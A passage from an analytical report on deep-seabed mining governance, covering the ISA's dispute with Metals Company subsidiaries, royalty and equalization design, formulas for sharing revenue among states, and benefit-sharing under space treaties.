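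NORI asked what legal basis the questions had and what procedure the commission would follow. The chair replied that the commission was not in session and could not answer until it met. NORI and TOML then took the Authority to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber in the first contentious cases brought under Part XI. They wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it decided the cases.

The Authority argued that the complaint was premature because the Authority had only asked questions and had reached no findings. The Chamber disagreed in its orders of 18 July 2026. It found that later compensation may not repair the damage to a contractor that loses the chance to answer an accusation at the right time. The Authority's promises of fair treatment were too general, and it had not answered NORI's request for clarification.

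But the Chamber let the inquiry continue. It unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions and procedures so that NORI could reply properly. It also told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The TOML order (*Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd v International Seabed Authority*, published by OGEL, 2026) has similar terms, but NORI's order also covers the extension of its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July.

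Both sides could claim something from the orders. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed them as protection for its subsidiaries, while the Authority said in its *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that it would continue to carry out its mandate. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the orders as preserving the Authority's supervision while adding safeguards to it. The Chamber also noted that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and may do only what UNCLOS, the Authority's rules and its contract permit, which may help the Authority later. The Chamber has yet to decide whether either company broke those rules, or whether the Authority treated them unfairly.

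Two days after the orders, the Council approved an extension of NORI's contract, for which NORI had requested five more years. Several governments insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. Refusing would have been risky while the case was pending, but by approving the extension the Authority gave up an early chance to make the company choose between the two systems. The Authority's other main sanction, terminating a contract, is hard to use because UNCLOS allows it only for serious, persistent and wilful violations after warnings, or for defying a binding legal decision.

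The timetable also favours the company. The Council gave the commission until July 2027 to supply the information that NORI and TOML had requested, and NOAA could issue a permit more than six months before then.

### What members can do about a non-member

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. For the United States, this depends on whether the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, which can bind states that never joined the treaty. In July 2026, Carvalho proposed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on that question and on whether members must refuse to recognise rights in minerals taken without a contract. Russia supported the request and China backed it in principle. Many others wanted more time to settle the wording, and the Assembly postponed the matter to 2027.

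Recognition may matter more in practice. UNCLOS members cannot cancel an American permit, but they have authority over companies in their own territory. The Metals Company has relied on Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, for its collection ship, and on a Japanese smelter for processing trials. If Switzerland and Japan prohibited such work, an American permit would be worth less, but they would be acting against their own companies, and the United States could retaliate.

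### The unfinished mining code

At the July 2026 meetings, delegates made some progress on the mining code, including rules on test mining and how to tell which state really controls a contractor. They still disagreed about liability for damage, the rights of coastal states, environmental costs and much of the financial regime. The Council asked the secretariat for another roadmap and scheduled further talks for March and July 2027. Many contractors have spent far less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the lack of mining rules.

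By the end of the meetings, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems to judge the damage, and some campaigners add that a moratorium would isolate companies that try to mine unilaterally. States that want the mining code finished reply that delay leaves companies without a lawful route to mining and makes the American route more attractive.

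Both sides are partly right. A hasty code could permit irreversible damage and might not bring The Metals Company back. But a pause inside the Authority binds only companies that need its contracts. Until 2025 nearly every company needed one, so states could prevent mining by not agreeing on rules. If the American alternative works, they would also have to persuade governments to keep ships, smelters and buyers away from the minerals.

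## Setting the royalty on seabed minerals

The unfinished mining code must set what contractors pay for ore that belongs to everyone. The charge has to be low enough that companies don't stay on land or apply to the United States for permission, but high enough that the first to arrive don't get common property cheaply. Negotiators agree more on the method than on the numbers. They favour a royalty on the metal in the ore, plus a share of profits from contractors whose sponsoring states tax them lightly.

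### The test in the 1994 Agreement

Under the 1994 Agreement, contractors must pay rates within the range charged to mines on land for similar minerals. The aim is to avoid giving seabed miners an artificial advantage or disadvantage. The International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Suspense Document* (2025), a collection of draft rules held over for later technical standards, quotes this test and two others: the system must be fair to both sides, and it should not be complicated. The Agreement suggests a royalty, or a royalty combined with a profit share.

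Mines on land pay different mixtures of royalties, income taxes and fees, so negotiators chose the effective tax rate as a common measure. This rate is the total a mine pays over its life to governments and, for seabed mines, to the Authority, divided by its profit before those payments. A mine that makes $10 billion in profit before those payments and pays $4.3 billion has an effective rate of 43 percent.

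The target is the average rate for land-based mining. *An equalization measure for deep-seabed mining in the Area* (Wilde, 2026), a presentation of a Commonwealth Secretariat official's personal views, puts that average at 43 percent. The International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) had already used that figure as an example, assuming a 25 percent corporate income tax in the sponsoring state. The Authority's *Summary of Intersessional Meeting of the Equalization Measure Informal Working Group* (2026) reports consensus on 43 percent by January 2026. The target includes payments to the sponsoring state, so the Authority would receive only part of it.

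Governments compete for mines partly by cutting taxes, and if they all charge less, the range the test allows for the seabed also falls.

### Charging for metal or for profit

A royalty is the easier charge to calculate. Under the draft standard, the contractor weighs and samples the ore as it goes aboard a transport ship. The value of each metal is the dry weight of the ore multiplied by the metal's average grade and its listed price that month. The average nickel grade is 1.4 percent at NORI-D, the Pacific site that The Metals Company plans to mine first, so a shipment of 50,000 dry tonnes at that grade would contain 700 tonnes of nickel. At an illustrative price of $16,000 a tonne, that nickel would be worth $11.2 million, and a 2.5 percent royalty on it would be $280,000. The contractor repeats the calculation for copper, cobalt and manganese.

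The contractor owes the royalty even in a year when it makes a loss. A profit share would fall to zero then, which protects the contractor but leaves the Authority without income. The table compares the two charges for an imaginary mine that costs $75 million a year to run. The rates are set so that both raise the same amount at the middle price.

| Annual sales | Profit before payment | Royalty of 7.5% | Left for contractor | Profit share of 30% | Left for contractor |
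|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | $5m | $6m | –$1m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| $100m | $25m | $7.5m | $17.5m | $7.5m | $17.5m |
| $120m | $45m | $9m | $36m | $13.5m | $31.5m |

When prices fall by a fifth, the royalty also falls by a fifth, but the profit share falls by four-fifths. An Authority that has to pay inspectors every year therefore has good reason to prefer a royalty, although with one it would miss much of the gain in a boom.

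Royalties are also harder to avoid than payments based on profit. To avoid a royalty, a contractor would have to misstate the weight or grade of a cargo, and a laboratory can retest the cargo. Profit also depends on costs, which come from the contractor's own books. A company can sell its nodules cheaply to its own refinery, or overpay a sister company for a ship, to move the profit to a country with lower taxes. This is easier with nodules because they have no market price yet.

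A contractor can also report less profit without any dishonesty. IGF's *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area* (2026), a presentation by an intergovernmental forum that advises on mining, gives the example of The Metals Company's "capital-light approach", which relies heavily on subcontractors. Profit that the subcontractors earn in the Area does not appear in the contractor's accounts, which reduces both the sponsoring state's corporate tax and any profit share owed to the Authority.

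The draft rules try to limit such losses. Contractors would calculate the profit share separately for each contract, and could not deduct interest or the cost of processing on land. If a contractor traded with a related company, the Authority could substitute the price that independent companies would have agreed. Enforcing these rules would require audits, and Wilde told the working group that the Authority should set up an audit capacity soon after it adopts the regulations. The Authority has no audit capacity now, and the companies it would audit have experienced tax advisers.

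### The rates under negotiation

The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026), which went to the Council in July, leaves royalty rates to a separate standard. The main proposal is a low rate for the first five years of commercial production, while the contractor recovers its investment, and a higher rate afterwards. Wilde modelled 2.5 percent followed by 7 percent, and IGF used 2.5 and 7.5 percent.

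The draft standard of December 2025 still contains competing figures:

- For the first five years, the rate is 2 or 3 percent, with a much higher alternative of 12 percent.
- After that, the rate rises with the value of the metal in each tonne of ore. The scale starts at 5 or 7.5 percent and ends at 9 or 12.5 percent. The higher alternative runs from 12 to 25 percent.

A sliding-scale royalty gives the Authority a larger share when prices are high, without requiring it to inspect contractors' profits. However, the rate does not adjust when a contractor's costs rise.

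The contractor pays on all the metal in the ore, including metal that a refinery will not recover, so the effective rates are higher than these percentages. IGF estimates that royalties of 2.5 and 7.5 percent of the metal's value would equal about 3.3 and 10 percent of the price the nodules would sell for. It still considers metal value a sensible base because it is simple and does not require a nodule price. The Council could change the base once a market for nodules exists.

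### The equalization measure

A royalty alone would not reach the 43 percent target. The rest has to come from taxes in the sponsoring state, which the Authority does not control and the state may waive to attract a contractor.

In Wilde's model, a mine subject to a 25 percent corporate tax would pay $3.7 billion to the Authority and $2.6 billion to its sponsoring state over its life. If the state exempted the mine from that tax, the Authority would still receive $3.7 billion, but the state would receive nothing. The exemption would reduce the contractor's payments from 43 percent of its profit to about 25 percent, giving it an advantage over mines on land and over contractors with stricter sponsors.

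The equalization measure is meant to remove that advantage. A contractor owes the Authority 25 percent of its profit, minus what it paid its sponsoring state in taxes and royalties on the mining. On a profit of 100, a contractor that paid its sponsor 20 owes the Authority 5, and one with a tax holiday owes 25. A contractor that paid its sponsor 30 owes nothing under the measure and can carry the extra 5 forward as a credit. All three also pay the ordinary royalty, which they deduct before calculating the profit.

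The draft definition of profit is generous about timing. Contractors deduct equipment in full when they buy it, and any loss grows by 10 percent a year until later profits cover it, in place of a deduction for interest. Suppose a contractor spends $500 million in its first year and then earns $300 million a year:

1. The loss grows to $550 million. The second year's earnings reduce it to $250 million, so no profit share is due.
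2. The remaining loss grows to $275 million. The third year's earnings leave a profit of $25 million, and the profit share is $6.25 million.
3. In the fourth year the full $300 million counts, and the profit share is $75 million. The contractor subtracts any credit for payments to its sponsor.

Under this rule a sponsoring state gains little by waiving its tax, because the contractor would have to pay the money to the Authority instead. If every sponsoring state therefore chose to collect its tax, the measure would raise almost nothing for the Authority but would still serve its purpose of discouraging waivers.

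Subsidies could be a weak point. To claim a credit, a contractor needs letters from the sponsor's tax office and an accounting firm confirming that it paid the tax in cash. But a state could collect the tax and then return the money as a subsidy. Wilde expects the measure to even out subsidies as well as tax exemptions, although the draft's list of what counts as revenue does not mention subsidies. A rejected alternative, the "hybrid", would have required an audit of subsidies and exemptions and charged contractors that received either an additional 8 percent royalty. The working group preferred the plain profit share because it was simpler, easier to administer and closer to practice on land.

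In March 2026, most Council members were ready to treat the matter as largely settled, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026). The Bulletin reported that by July it was no longer on the list of outstanding issues, though Brazil said it might need further input. The regulation is still in square brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed on.

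### The MIT model and its successor

Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, so all these revenue figures come from models. The best known is a discounted cash-flow model that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the Authority. It estimates a mine's costs and sales year by year, gives less weight to money that arrives later, and calculates the return to investors after all payments. Negotiators can use it to see how different royalties would affect that return.

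The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. IGF based its 2023 model on MIT's, using economic data collected from contractors. In March 2026 it switched to The Metals Company's newer studies, including one for NORI-D.

| Over the life of the mine | 2023 model, based on MIT's | 2026 update, NORI-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ore produced (dry tonnes) | 95 million | 118 million |
| Years of production | 25 | 19 |
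| Sales | $51.2 billion | $58.6 billion |
| Costs of mining and refining | $20.6 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Profit before tax | $30.6 billion | $13.6 billion |

Expected sales are 14 percent higher in the newer figures than in the older model, but costs are more than twice as high and profit is less than half as large. If the newer figures are right, contractors have much less profit to share, and a given royalty takes a larger part of it.

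IGF calculates an effective tax rate of 46.3 percent for NORI-D and 39.8 percent for a larger project covering other sites held by NORI and TOML. Wilde cites IGF's average for the two, 43 percent, as support for the design. This support is fairly weak, because IGF also found that the rate for NORI-D could vary between 40 and 70 percent with prices, output and costs. The royalty causes much of this variation, since it takes a larger share of profit as profit shrinks. The 43 percent is therefore better understood as an average under expected conditions than as the rate each mine will pay.

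In March, one delegate also questioned the use of an optimistic scenario designed for investors, and India objected that the data came largely from the Pacific, with too little from the Indian Ocean. If metal prices fall and profits are lower than the scenario forecasts, the Authority will collect less than it expected, and contractors will pay a higher effective rate than negotiators intended.

### Why gross revenue is not profit

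*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a 2026 study by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, uses the MIT model to project revenue from six mines. Greenpeace, which supports a moratorium on seabed mining, commissioned the study. It projects that contractors would receive 98 percent of gross revenue in 2028–2030, or $5.4 billion a year in 2018 dollars, and 94 percent in 2031–2035, or $12.1 billion a year.

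Gross revenue is the money from sales before the contractor pays for ships, fuel, crews or refining. A royalty of 2 percent of sales leaves the contractor with 98 percent, whether the mine is very profitable or close to bankruptcy. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of whether the deal is fair. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge that the figures are before costs and that public information does not allow a reliable estimate of profit.

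Figures in IGF's update allow a rough calculation for one site, NORI-D. Of every $100 in sales, about $77 would go on costs, $6.30 to the Authority, $4.40 to the sponsoring state and $12.50 to shareholders. The Authority would receive about 6 percent of revenue, or 27 percent of profit. Both percentages describe the same payment, so campaigners can quote the lower one and companies the higher. To judge fairness, it seems more useful to compare the Authority with shareholders, who would receive about twice as much in return for risking their capital.

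### What remains undecided

The Council still has to choose the royalty rates and decide how far to extend the initial exemption that UNCLOS gives the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Members have not agreed whether the exemption should also cover the Enterprise's joint ventures. A broad exemption might help the Enterprise find partners, but it could also let private companies avoid the royalty by taking the Enterprise on as a minor partner.

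Environmental costs could change the total much more. One proposal would add a second royalty for damage such as lost biodiversity, lost genetic material with possible medical uses, and disturbance of carbon stored in the ocean. Many delegates supported the idea in March, while others thought it premature because scientists know too little to price the damage. IGF calculates that an extra 1 percent royalty would raise the effective rate for NORI-D from 46 to 49 percent, and an extra 10 percent would raise it to 77 percent. If the new charge counts towards the 43 percent target, the Authority would have to cut its ordinary royalty; otherwise, contractors could argue they are paying more than the 1994 Agreement allows.

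Members also disagree about financial incentives for contractors. IGF estimates that reducing the royalty to 1.25 percent at first and 5 percent later would lower the Authority's share of NORI-D's profit from 27 to 18 percent. Most of the difference would go to shareholders, and some to the sponsoring state, because a lower royalty leaves more income to tax. Charging companies that sell their mining rights at a profit has broader support. Without such a charge, an early contractor could make a large gain from common property before anyone had mined it.

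The Council will have to guess when it sets the rates, so its power to revise them matters. Under one draft, the first review would begin five years after commercial production starts anywhere in the Area. The Council could then change the rates for new contracts and for mines that had been producing for at least five years. Replacing the system, such as by moving from a royalty to a profit share, would require the written consent of existing contractors, so the form of the charge may be harder to correct later than its level. Members have yet to agree on the review rules, and several delegates stressed in July that contractors need predictable payments.

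## Dividing the seabed money among states

Whatever royalty the Council chooses, most of the Authority's members would receive little of it at first, because other claims must be paid before the money is shared. The Authority's Finance Committee, which advises on dividing the remainder, has been working on the rules since 2018. It has a formula that its members consider a useful starting point, but the payments would be so small that the Committee is also developing a common fund.

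### What comes off first

The contractors' money must first cover the Authority's running costs, which are about $15 million a year under the approved budget for 2027 and 2028 and will rise once there are mines to inspect. The Enterprise may also receive funds, but the Authority's 2021 study of sharing rules assumed that the Enterprise would get nothing, since members no longer have to finance its mining. Some money would also go into an Economic Assistance Fund for developing countries hurt by seabed mining, and states can share the rest.

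Suppose one mine pays the Authority $100 million in a year, which is within the range of the MIT model's recent estimates. Running costs take $15 million. Nobody has set the size of the assistance fund. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report that the Authority requested, cites an article that assumed 25 percent of revenue for illustration, which would take another $25 million. The remaining $60 million would average about $350,000 for each of the Authority's 172 member states.

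A bigger mine would raise more money to share. Cooper estimates that NORI-D could pay $240 million to $285 million a year at full production. This is probably too high for an average year, since IGF's figures for the same site come to an average of about $195 million a year over the life of the mine.

The first claim also affects how the money is divided among states, because royalties would gradually replace members' dues. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the dues for 2026 are about $10.8 million, and the rates for 2027 and 2028 will range from 0.01 to 22 percent of the total. If royalties replaced dues of that size, a state paying the top rate would save about $2.4 million a year, and one paying the lowest rate would save about $1,100. The first benefit from seabed mining would therefore go mainly to large and rich economies.

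The assistance fund could take up far more of the Authority's revenue than running costs do. A 2020 study for the Authority identified the 13 developing countries that seabed mining was most likely to harm, but did not estimate how much help they would need. In July 2026 Oceans North, a conservation group, told delegates about a newer study that estimated the land-based mining industry's losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year, more than the Authority's likely revenue that year. The group concluded that the Authority could not pay compensation and still have a surplus to share, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

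That conclusion assumes that the Authority would have to compensate for every loss. The treaty covers only serious harm, and the Council decides how much money the fund receives. But the study suggests that some countries could lose much more from seabed mining than they would gain from their share of the money. It found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. Under the Authority's preferred formula, the country would receive 3.5 percent, which is $2.1 million of a $60 million pot or $35 million of a $1 billion one.

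An Economic Planning Commission is supposed to work out who qualifies for assistance, but it does not exist yet. In July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the Commission's members, to the "profound regret" of the African Group, and postponed the matter until 2027.

### The geometric-mean formula

The Authority started from the method the UN uses to set members' dues, which takes account of national income, but reversed the effect of income so that poorer countries receive more. Each state's weight is the mean income per head of all member states divided by its own income per head. A country with half the mean income per head, for example, has a weight of 2.

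The International Seabed Authority's 2022 policy brief compares three ways of combining this weight with population. The one it prefers is the geometric mean:

**A state's share = √(population share × weight) ÷ the sum of √(population share × weight) over all states**

Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 100 percent. The simplest alternative, which the Authority calls the original formula, leaves out the square root. The table applies both formulas to three imaginary states, whose mean income is about $20,667.

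| State | Population share | Income per head | Weight | √(population share × weight) | Share with the square root | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $2,000 | 10.33 | 2.49 | 71.5% | 90.4% |
| B | 30% | $10,000 | 2.07 | 0.79 | 22.6% | 9.0% |
| C | 10% | $50,000 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 5.8% | 0.6% |

State A's share of the money is larger than its share of the population under both formulas. The square root narrows the gaps, so A gets about 12 times as much as C instead of 150 times. The mean income does not affect the result because it appears in every state's weight and cancels out.

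Negotiators can also favour poor states more strongly by raising the weight to a higher power. If they square the weight but still take the square root of the whole product, A gets 86 percent, B 12 percent and C just over 1 percent. When the Authority tried this formula on its actual members, more states lost than gained.

In the policy brief's figures for real countries, the square root matters most for India:

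| Country | Share of population | Share with the square root | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | 7.23% | 27.72% |
| China | 21.23% | 3.34% | 5.90% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | 3.19% | 5.41% |
| Pakistan | 3.19% | 3.18% | 5.38% |
| Bangladesh | 2.45% | 2.72% | 3.93% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | 0.0125% | under 0.001% |

The Authority found that, of the three formulas, the geometric mean produced the least inequality and the greatest gain in global welfare. But its chart measures inequality among states, so any rule that keeps a single state from taking a large part of the money will tend to do well. India is poorer than the average member, yet its share would be little more than a third of what it would get if every person were paid equally. If India were four countries of equal size and income, they would together receive nearly twice as much. The formula is a compromise between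 equal claims for states and equal claims for people, and UNCLOS left open how to balance the two.

The division also depends on income data that may be unreliable. The brief puts Somalia's income at $107 per person, which makes Somalia one of the largest beneficiaries. If the true figure were four times as high, Somalia's share would fall by about half.

A third version drops the square root and sets a minimum and maximum share. Cooper's table of payments from a $250 million pot seems to use this version, although the accompanying text describes the geometric mean. India would receive the maximum, $40.8 million, compared with about $18 million under the geometric mean. Barbados, Belize, Fiji, the Maldives and Singapore would each receive $28,788. A minimum protects small states from getting almost nothing, but it ignores need. Singapore would receive the same amount as Belize, even though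 its income per head is more than 12 times as high.

### Why the Authority turned to a fund

In 2025 the economist Dale Squires, who had contributed to the 2021 study, tested an updated formula for the Finance Committee. It used newer data and took account of a UN index of countries' vulnerability to shocks. Squires modelled how $500 million would be shared, about what five mines would pay in a year under the MIT model, before any deductions. The average state would receive $2.98 million. Payments per head would range from $0.01 to $76.43, but only a tiny country could receive anything near the top figure, because paying $76 to each of a million people would use up 15 percent of the money.

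Dividing half a billion dollars among states would give most governments a few million at best, often only a few cents per resident. Squires therefore recommended putting the money into a Common Heritage Fund. A government can do little with so small a share, but the combined sum could pay for research and training that benefit many countries. The UN Secretary-General gave a similar warning in 1971, saying that direct payments might lead to a "fragmentation of financial resources" until revenues became large.

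Cooper also argues that because ore can be sold only once, a country that spends the proceeds on current consumption leaves future generations poorer, while one that invests them in skills, equipment or nature may not. This is a good reason to invest the money, but less clearly a reason to prefer the proposed fund. Under the Finance Committee's draft objectives, the fund is meant to spend its income on worthwhile projects, not build up wealth. If the fund paid for a short training course, that might benefit future generations less than a school that a government built with its own share.

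Cash is also simpler and cheaper to administer. Cooper acknowledges that critics of other international funds complain of high costs, slow payments and application procedures that disadvantage the poorest countries.

### How the fund would work

The fund would be an account within the Authority and would focus at first on knowledge and skills related to the deep sea and high seas. Cooper proposes two grant channels, or "windows". One would pay for regional training and research centres. The other would set aside a maximum amount for each eligible state, using the geometric mean adjusted for vulnerability. A state would have to apply with a suitable project to receive any of this money.

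To make applying easier, Cooper suggests preparation grants of up to $15,000 and decisions within 120 days. Applying could still take more work than the money justifies. If $60 million were allocated using the shares in the 2022 brief, Tuvalu could receive at most $7,500, half the maximum preparation grant. The adjustment for vulnerability might raise that limit, but small states would probably do better to apply together or receive cash.

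The draft rules would also let the Authority's secretariat propose projects, manage the money and monitor the results. Cooper recommends that the secretariat not write proposals and that outside experts score them. Otherwise the fund could support projects that suit the Authority more than the countries entitled to benefit.

### The objection that a fund guarantees nothing

The Greenpeace-commissioned study by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet accepts that research and training are legitimate benefits under UNCLOS. But it argues that the Authority has turned to them because there is too little money to share, and not because states chose them as the fairest option. It estimates what countries would receive each year from six mines under Squires's sharing rule, in 2018 dollars:

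| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African state | $344,000 | $1,775,000 | $3,448,000 |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2,334,000 | $12,169,000 | $23,638,000 |

The earliest payments would equal roughly 0.001 percent of national income. The dates look too early, since the mining code is unfinished. Brazil's figures may also be too high, because they imply a share of about 3.3 percent, twice its share in Squires's own test. Correcting them would not weaken the study's main point, since Brazil's payments would be even smaller.

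Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that none of the proposals guarantees developing countries a minimum payment. Both cash payments and the fund depend on what remains after the other claims. A cash formula would automatically give a state its share of any surplus, while under Cooper's plan for the fund, a state could receive nothing if it did not apply or its application failed. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit group that follows the talks, made a similar point in July, contrasting an application process with revenue that belongs to states "as of right".

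A guaranteed sum in dollars would need another source of money in years when mines earned little, and members are unlikely to pay higher dues to provide it. A guaranteed percentage would be easier to afford, though it could still be worth very little. Combining cash for states that want it with a fund for projects that need pooled money might meet more of the objections. Cooper's report allows for this, provided states agree on how to split the revenue.

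The Finance Committee had not chosen between the fund and direct payments by July 2026. It discussed whether to set conditions on how recipients use the money. Costa Rica complained that members had not properly discussed the alternatives, and several countries wanted the rules settled before mining begins. The committee is due to give the Council a comparison of the two approaches in 2027.

### What the Authority has delivered so far

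There are no royalties to share yet, so the benefits have mainly been training and information. Exploration contractors must provide training places for people from developing countries, and they submit environmental data that the Authority publishes in an online database called DeepData.

It is hard to tell how much lasting good the training has done. At the July meetings many members praised it, but the African Group asked for an assessment of who had benefited, whether the courses met countries' priorities, and whether the trainees' institutions had gained anything permanent. Such an assessment would be more useful than a count of training places, since a scientist whose home country has no research ship may not be able to use the training.

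The data have clearer value, because researchers can use them whether or not mining begins. But their quality is uneven. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of ocean experts, warned that some contractors sample the seabed more intensively than others, which may leave considerable gaps in knowledge of its condition before mining.

The Authority also has a Partnership Fund for research and training, which held $1.38 million in June 2026. Four member states (France, Greece, China and Mexico) had contributed about $205,000 in total by 2025, and the Assembly has allowed transfers from an older research endowment. Another trust fund, which helps experts from developing countries attend the Authority's technical and financial committees, was overdrawn by $115,418. Members' reluctance to contribute suggests that a Common Heritage Fund would stay small until royalties arrive.

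### Offshore revenue under Article 82

UNCLOS has a second sharing arrangement, which does not depend on mining in the Area. A coastal state has the right to exploit the oil, gas and minerals of its continental shelf, which can extend more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Article 82 requires the state to share part of the proceeds from what it extracts beyond 200 nautical miles.

A state owes nothing for the first five years of production at each site. It then owes 1 percent of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth. For an oil field producing $1 billion of oil a year, the state would owe $10 million in year six and $70 million a year from year twelve. A developing country is exempt from paying on any mineral it is a net importer of.

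The treaty sets the rates, so states do not have to negotiate them as they do for the Area. The main unsettled question is again how to divide the money. Article 82 gives particular weight to the least developed and landlocked countries. The International Seabed Authority's 2021 study, *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, tested a version of its formula with a slightly stronger weight for poor landlocked states.

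Members disagree about whether this money could also go into a fund. The International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future* describes the Authority as only a conduit that must pass the money on to the states that have joined UNCLOS. Cooper argues for a fund because the article requires payment "through the Authority" and does not require direct payment to states. But under the same sentence, the Authority "shall distribute them to States Parties", which makes a fund that pays only for approved projects harder to justify.

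## Relying on a general promise to share in outer space

Article 82 of UNCLOS fixes the rate a coastal state owes and the year its payments begin. The Outer Space Treaty, adopted 16 years earlier, contains only a general promise that space activities will benefit every country. Governments have since shared many benefits of space, including satellite images and telephone links, but through separate arrangements with their own terms.

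### What the treaty promises

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and calls this activity "the province of all mankind". It also leaves every state free to explore and use space. Article II bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or by "any other means".

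The treaty establishes no authority, royalty or fund, imposes no duty to pay, and does not define "benefit". Its more specific provisions require states to report the nature, locations and results of their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable", and to open their stations on the Moon to visitors from other parties on a reciprocal basis.

The negotiators seem to have been thinking mainly of sharing knowledge. Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, finds statements from the talks suggesting that the clause was meant to cover scientific data and research findings, and Bird reads the record similarly. Some delegates wanted to move the clause to the preamble, but the delegate of the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) objected that this would make it only theoretical. The clause stayed in Article I, but with no mechanism for applying it.

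Deplano groups scholars' interpretations of the promise into three:

- States must avoid harming other countries' interests, but need not hand anything over.
- Space activities must bring some benefit to all states, however unequal the amounts.
- Every state must benefit in substance, which depends on whether it can actually use what it receives.

Suppose a company extracts ice on the Moon and sells it as rocket fuel. Under the first interpretation, it owes nothing as long as others remain free to do the same. Under the second, publishing its survey data might be enough. The third might entitle a country with no space programme to training or part of the proceeds. No institution is responsible for choosing between these interpretations, and Deplano finds that states have largely overlooked the obligation. She proposes a proportionality test for deciding case by case how much a company or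 state should share. The test would give a court a standard to apply, but states would first have to accept it and let a court use it.

Developing countries tried to make the promise more specific. In 1986 a group of delegations asked the legal subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN's space committee, to take up benefit-sharing. This led in 1996 to a General Assembly declaration on international cooperation in space. Under the declaration, states should take particular account of developing countries' needs, but each state remains free to decide every aspect of its participation, on terms acceptable to both sides. Contracts should also respect intellectual property. A government with satellites could therefore still choose whom to help, with what and at what price.

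### Why few states joined the Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement went further. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, the principle that states were then negotiating for the seabed. Its parties promise to set up an international regime once exploitation "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for the states that contributed to exploring the Moon.

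Article 11 was a compromise that put off deciding the royalty, the voting rules and who would be allowed to mine. A country that might one day mine the Moon would have to accept common ownership without knowing these terms, which was a large commitment in return for very little. Developing countries mostly stayed out too, which Deplano takes as a sign that they did not support the principle. A simpler explanation may be that, without any major space power in the agreement, its members had nothing to share.

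The Moon Agreement had 17 parties in January 2025, according to the United Nations' official status list, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also lists a ratification by Colombia in March 2024, which would bring the total to 18. The United States, Russia and China never signed. France and India signed but did not ratify, according to Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*.

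According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023 and left a year later. No state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Less than six months before giving notice, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, American-led principles for exploring the Moon that permit mining. Finnigan (2023), who welcomed the withdrawal, suggests that Article 11 was the reason. The timing is consistent with this, but the Saudi government gave no explanation, according to Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Accords and remain in the Moon Agreement, so these governments have not felt obliged to choose between the two.

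### How states came to permit space mining

The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining. Bird notes that a French delegate asked in 1966 whether "use" of the Moon could include extracting minerals, though he found the idea hard to imagine. Several countries have since answered yes in their own laws:

- In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies. The law disclaims any American sovereignty over the bodies themselves.
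- Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law stating that space resources can be owned. It requires companies to get authorisation for their missions.
- The United Arab Emirates provided for permits to extract and trade space resources in 2019.
- Japan passed a law in 2021 that gives licensed companies ownership of what they mine under an approved plan.

None of these laws requires a payment to other countries.

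The Artemis Accords, which eight countries signed in 2020, extended this position to a much larger group. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. According to NASA (2026), Türkiye, a party to the Moon Agreement, signed in August 2026, and in October NASA welcomed Vietnam as the 78th signatory. The Accords are not legally binding, but they could still influence the law, because the way parties apply a treaty can affect its interpretation if it shows that they agree on its meaning. China and Russia have not signed, so the Accords do not show agreement among all the main space powers.

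Supporters of space mining rely on the same high-seas fishing rule that came up in the seabed debates. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans the appropriation of outer space and celestial bodies, and they argue that extracted ice is neither. Bird finds further support in the seabed debates, where some delegates said in 1969 that a ban worded like Article II would not prevent exploitation. UNCLOS extended its ban to the minerals themselves, but the Outer Space Treaty has no such wording.

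Opponents reply that mining removes part of the celestial body, whereas fishing leaves the sea intact. Fish also move and reproduce, while a deposit of ice stays in one place and does not grow back. A company that works the best deposit for 20 years, and asks others to keep away for safety, may in practice occupy it, and Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans appropriation by occupation or "any other means". It is also not obvious how a government can grant ownership of something it does not own.

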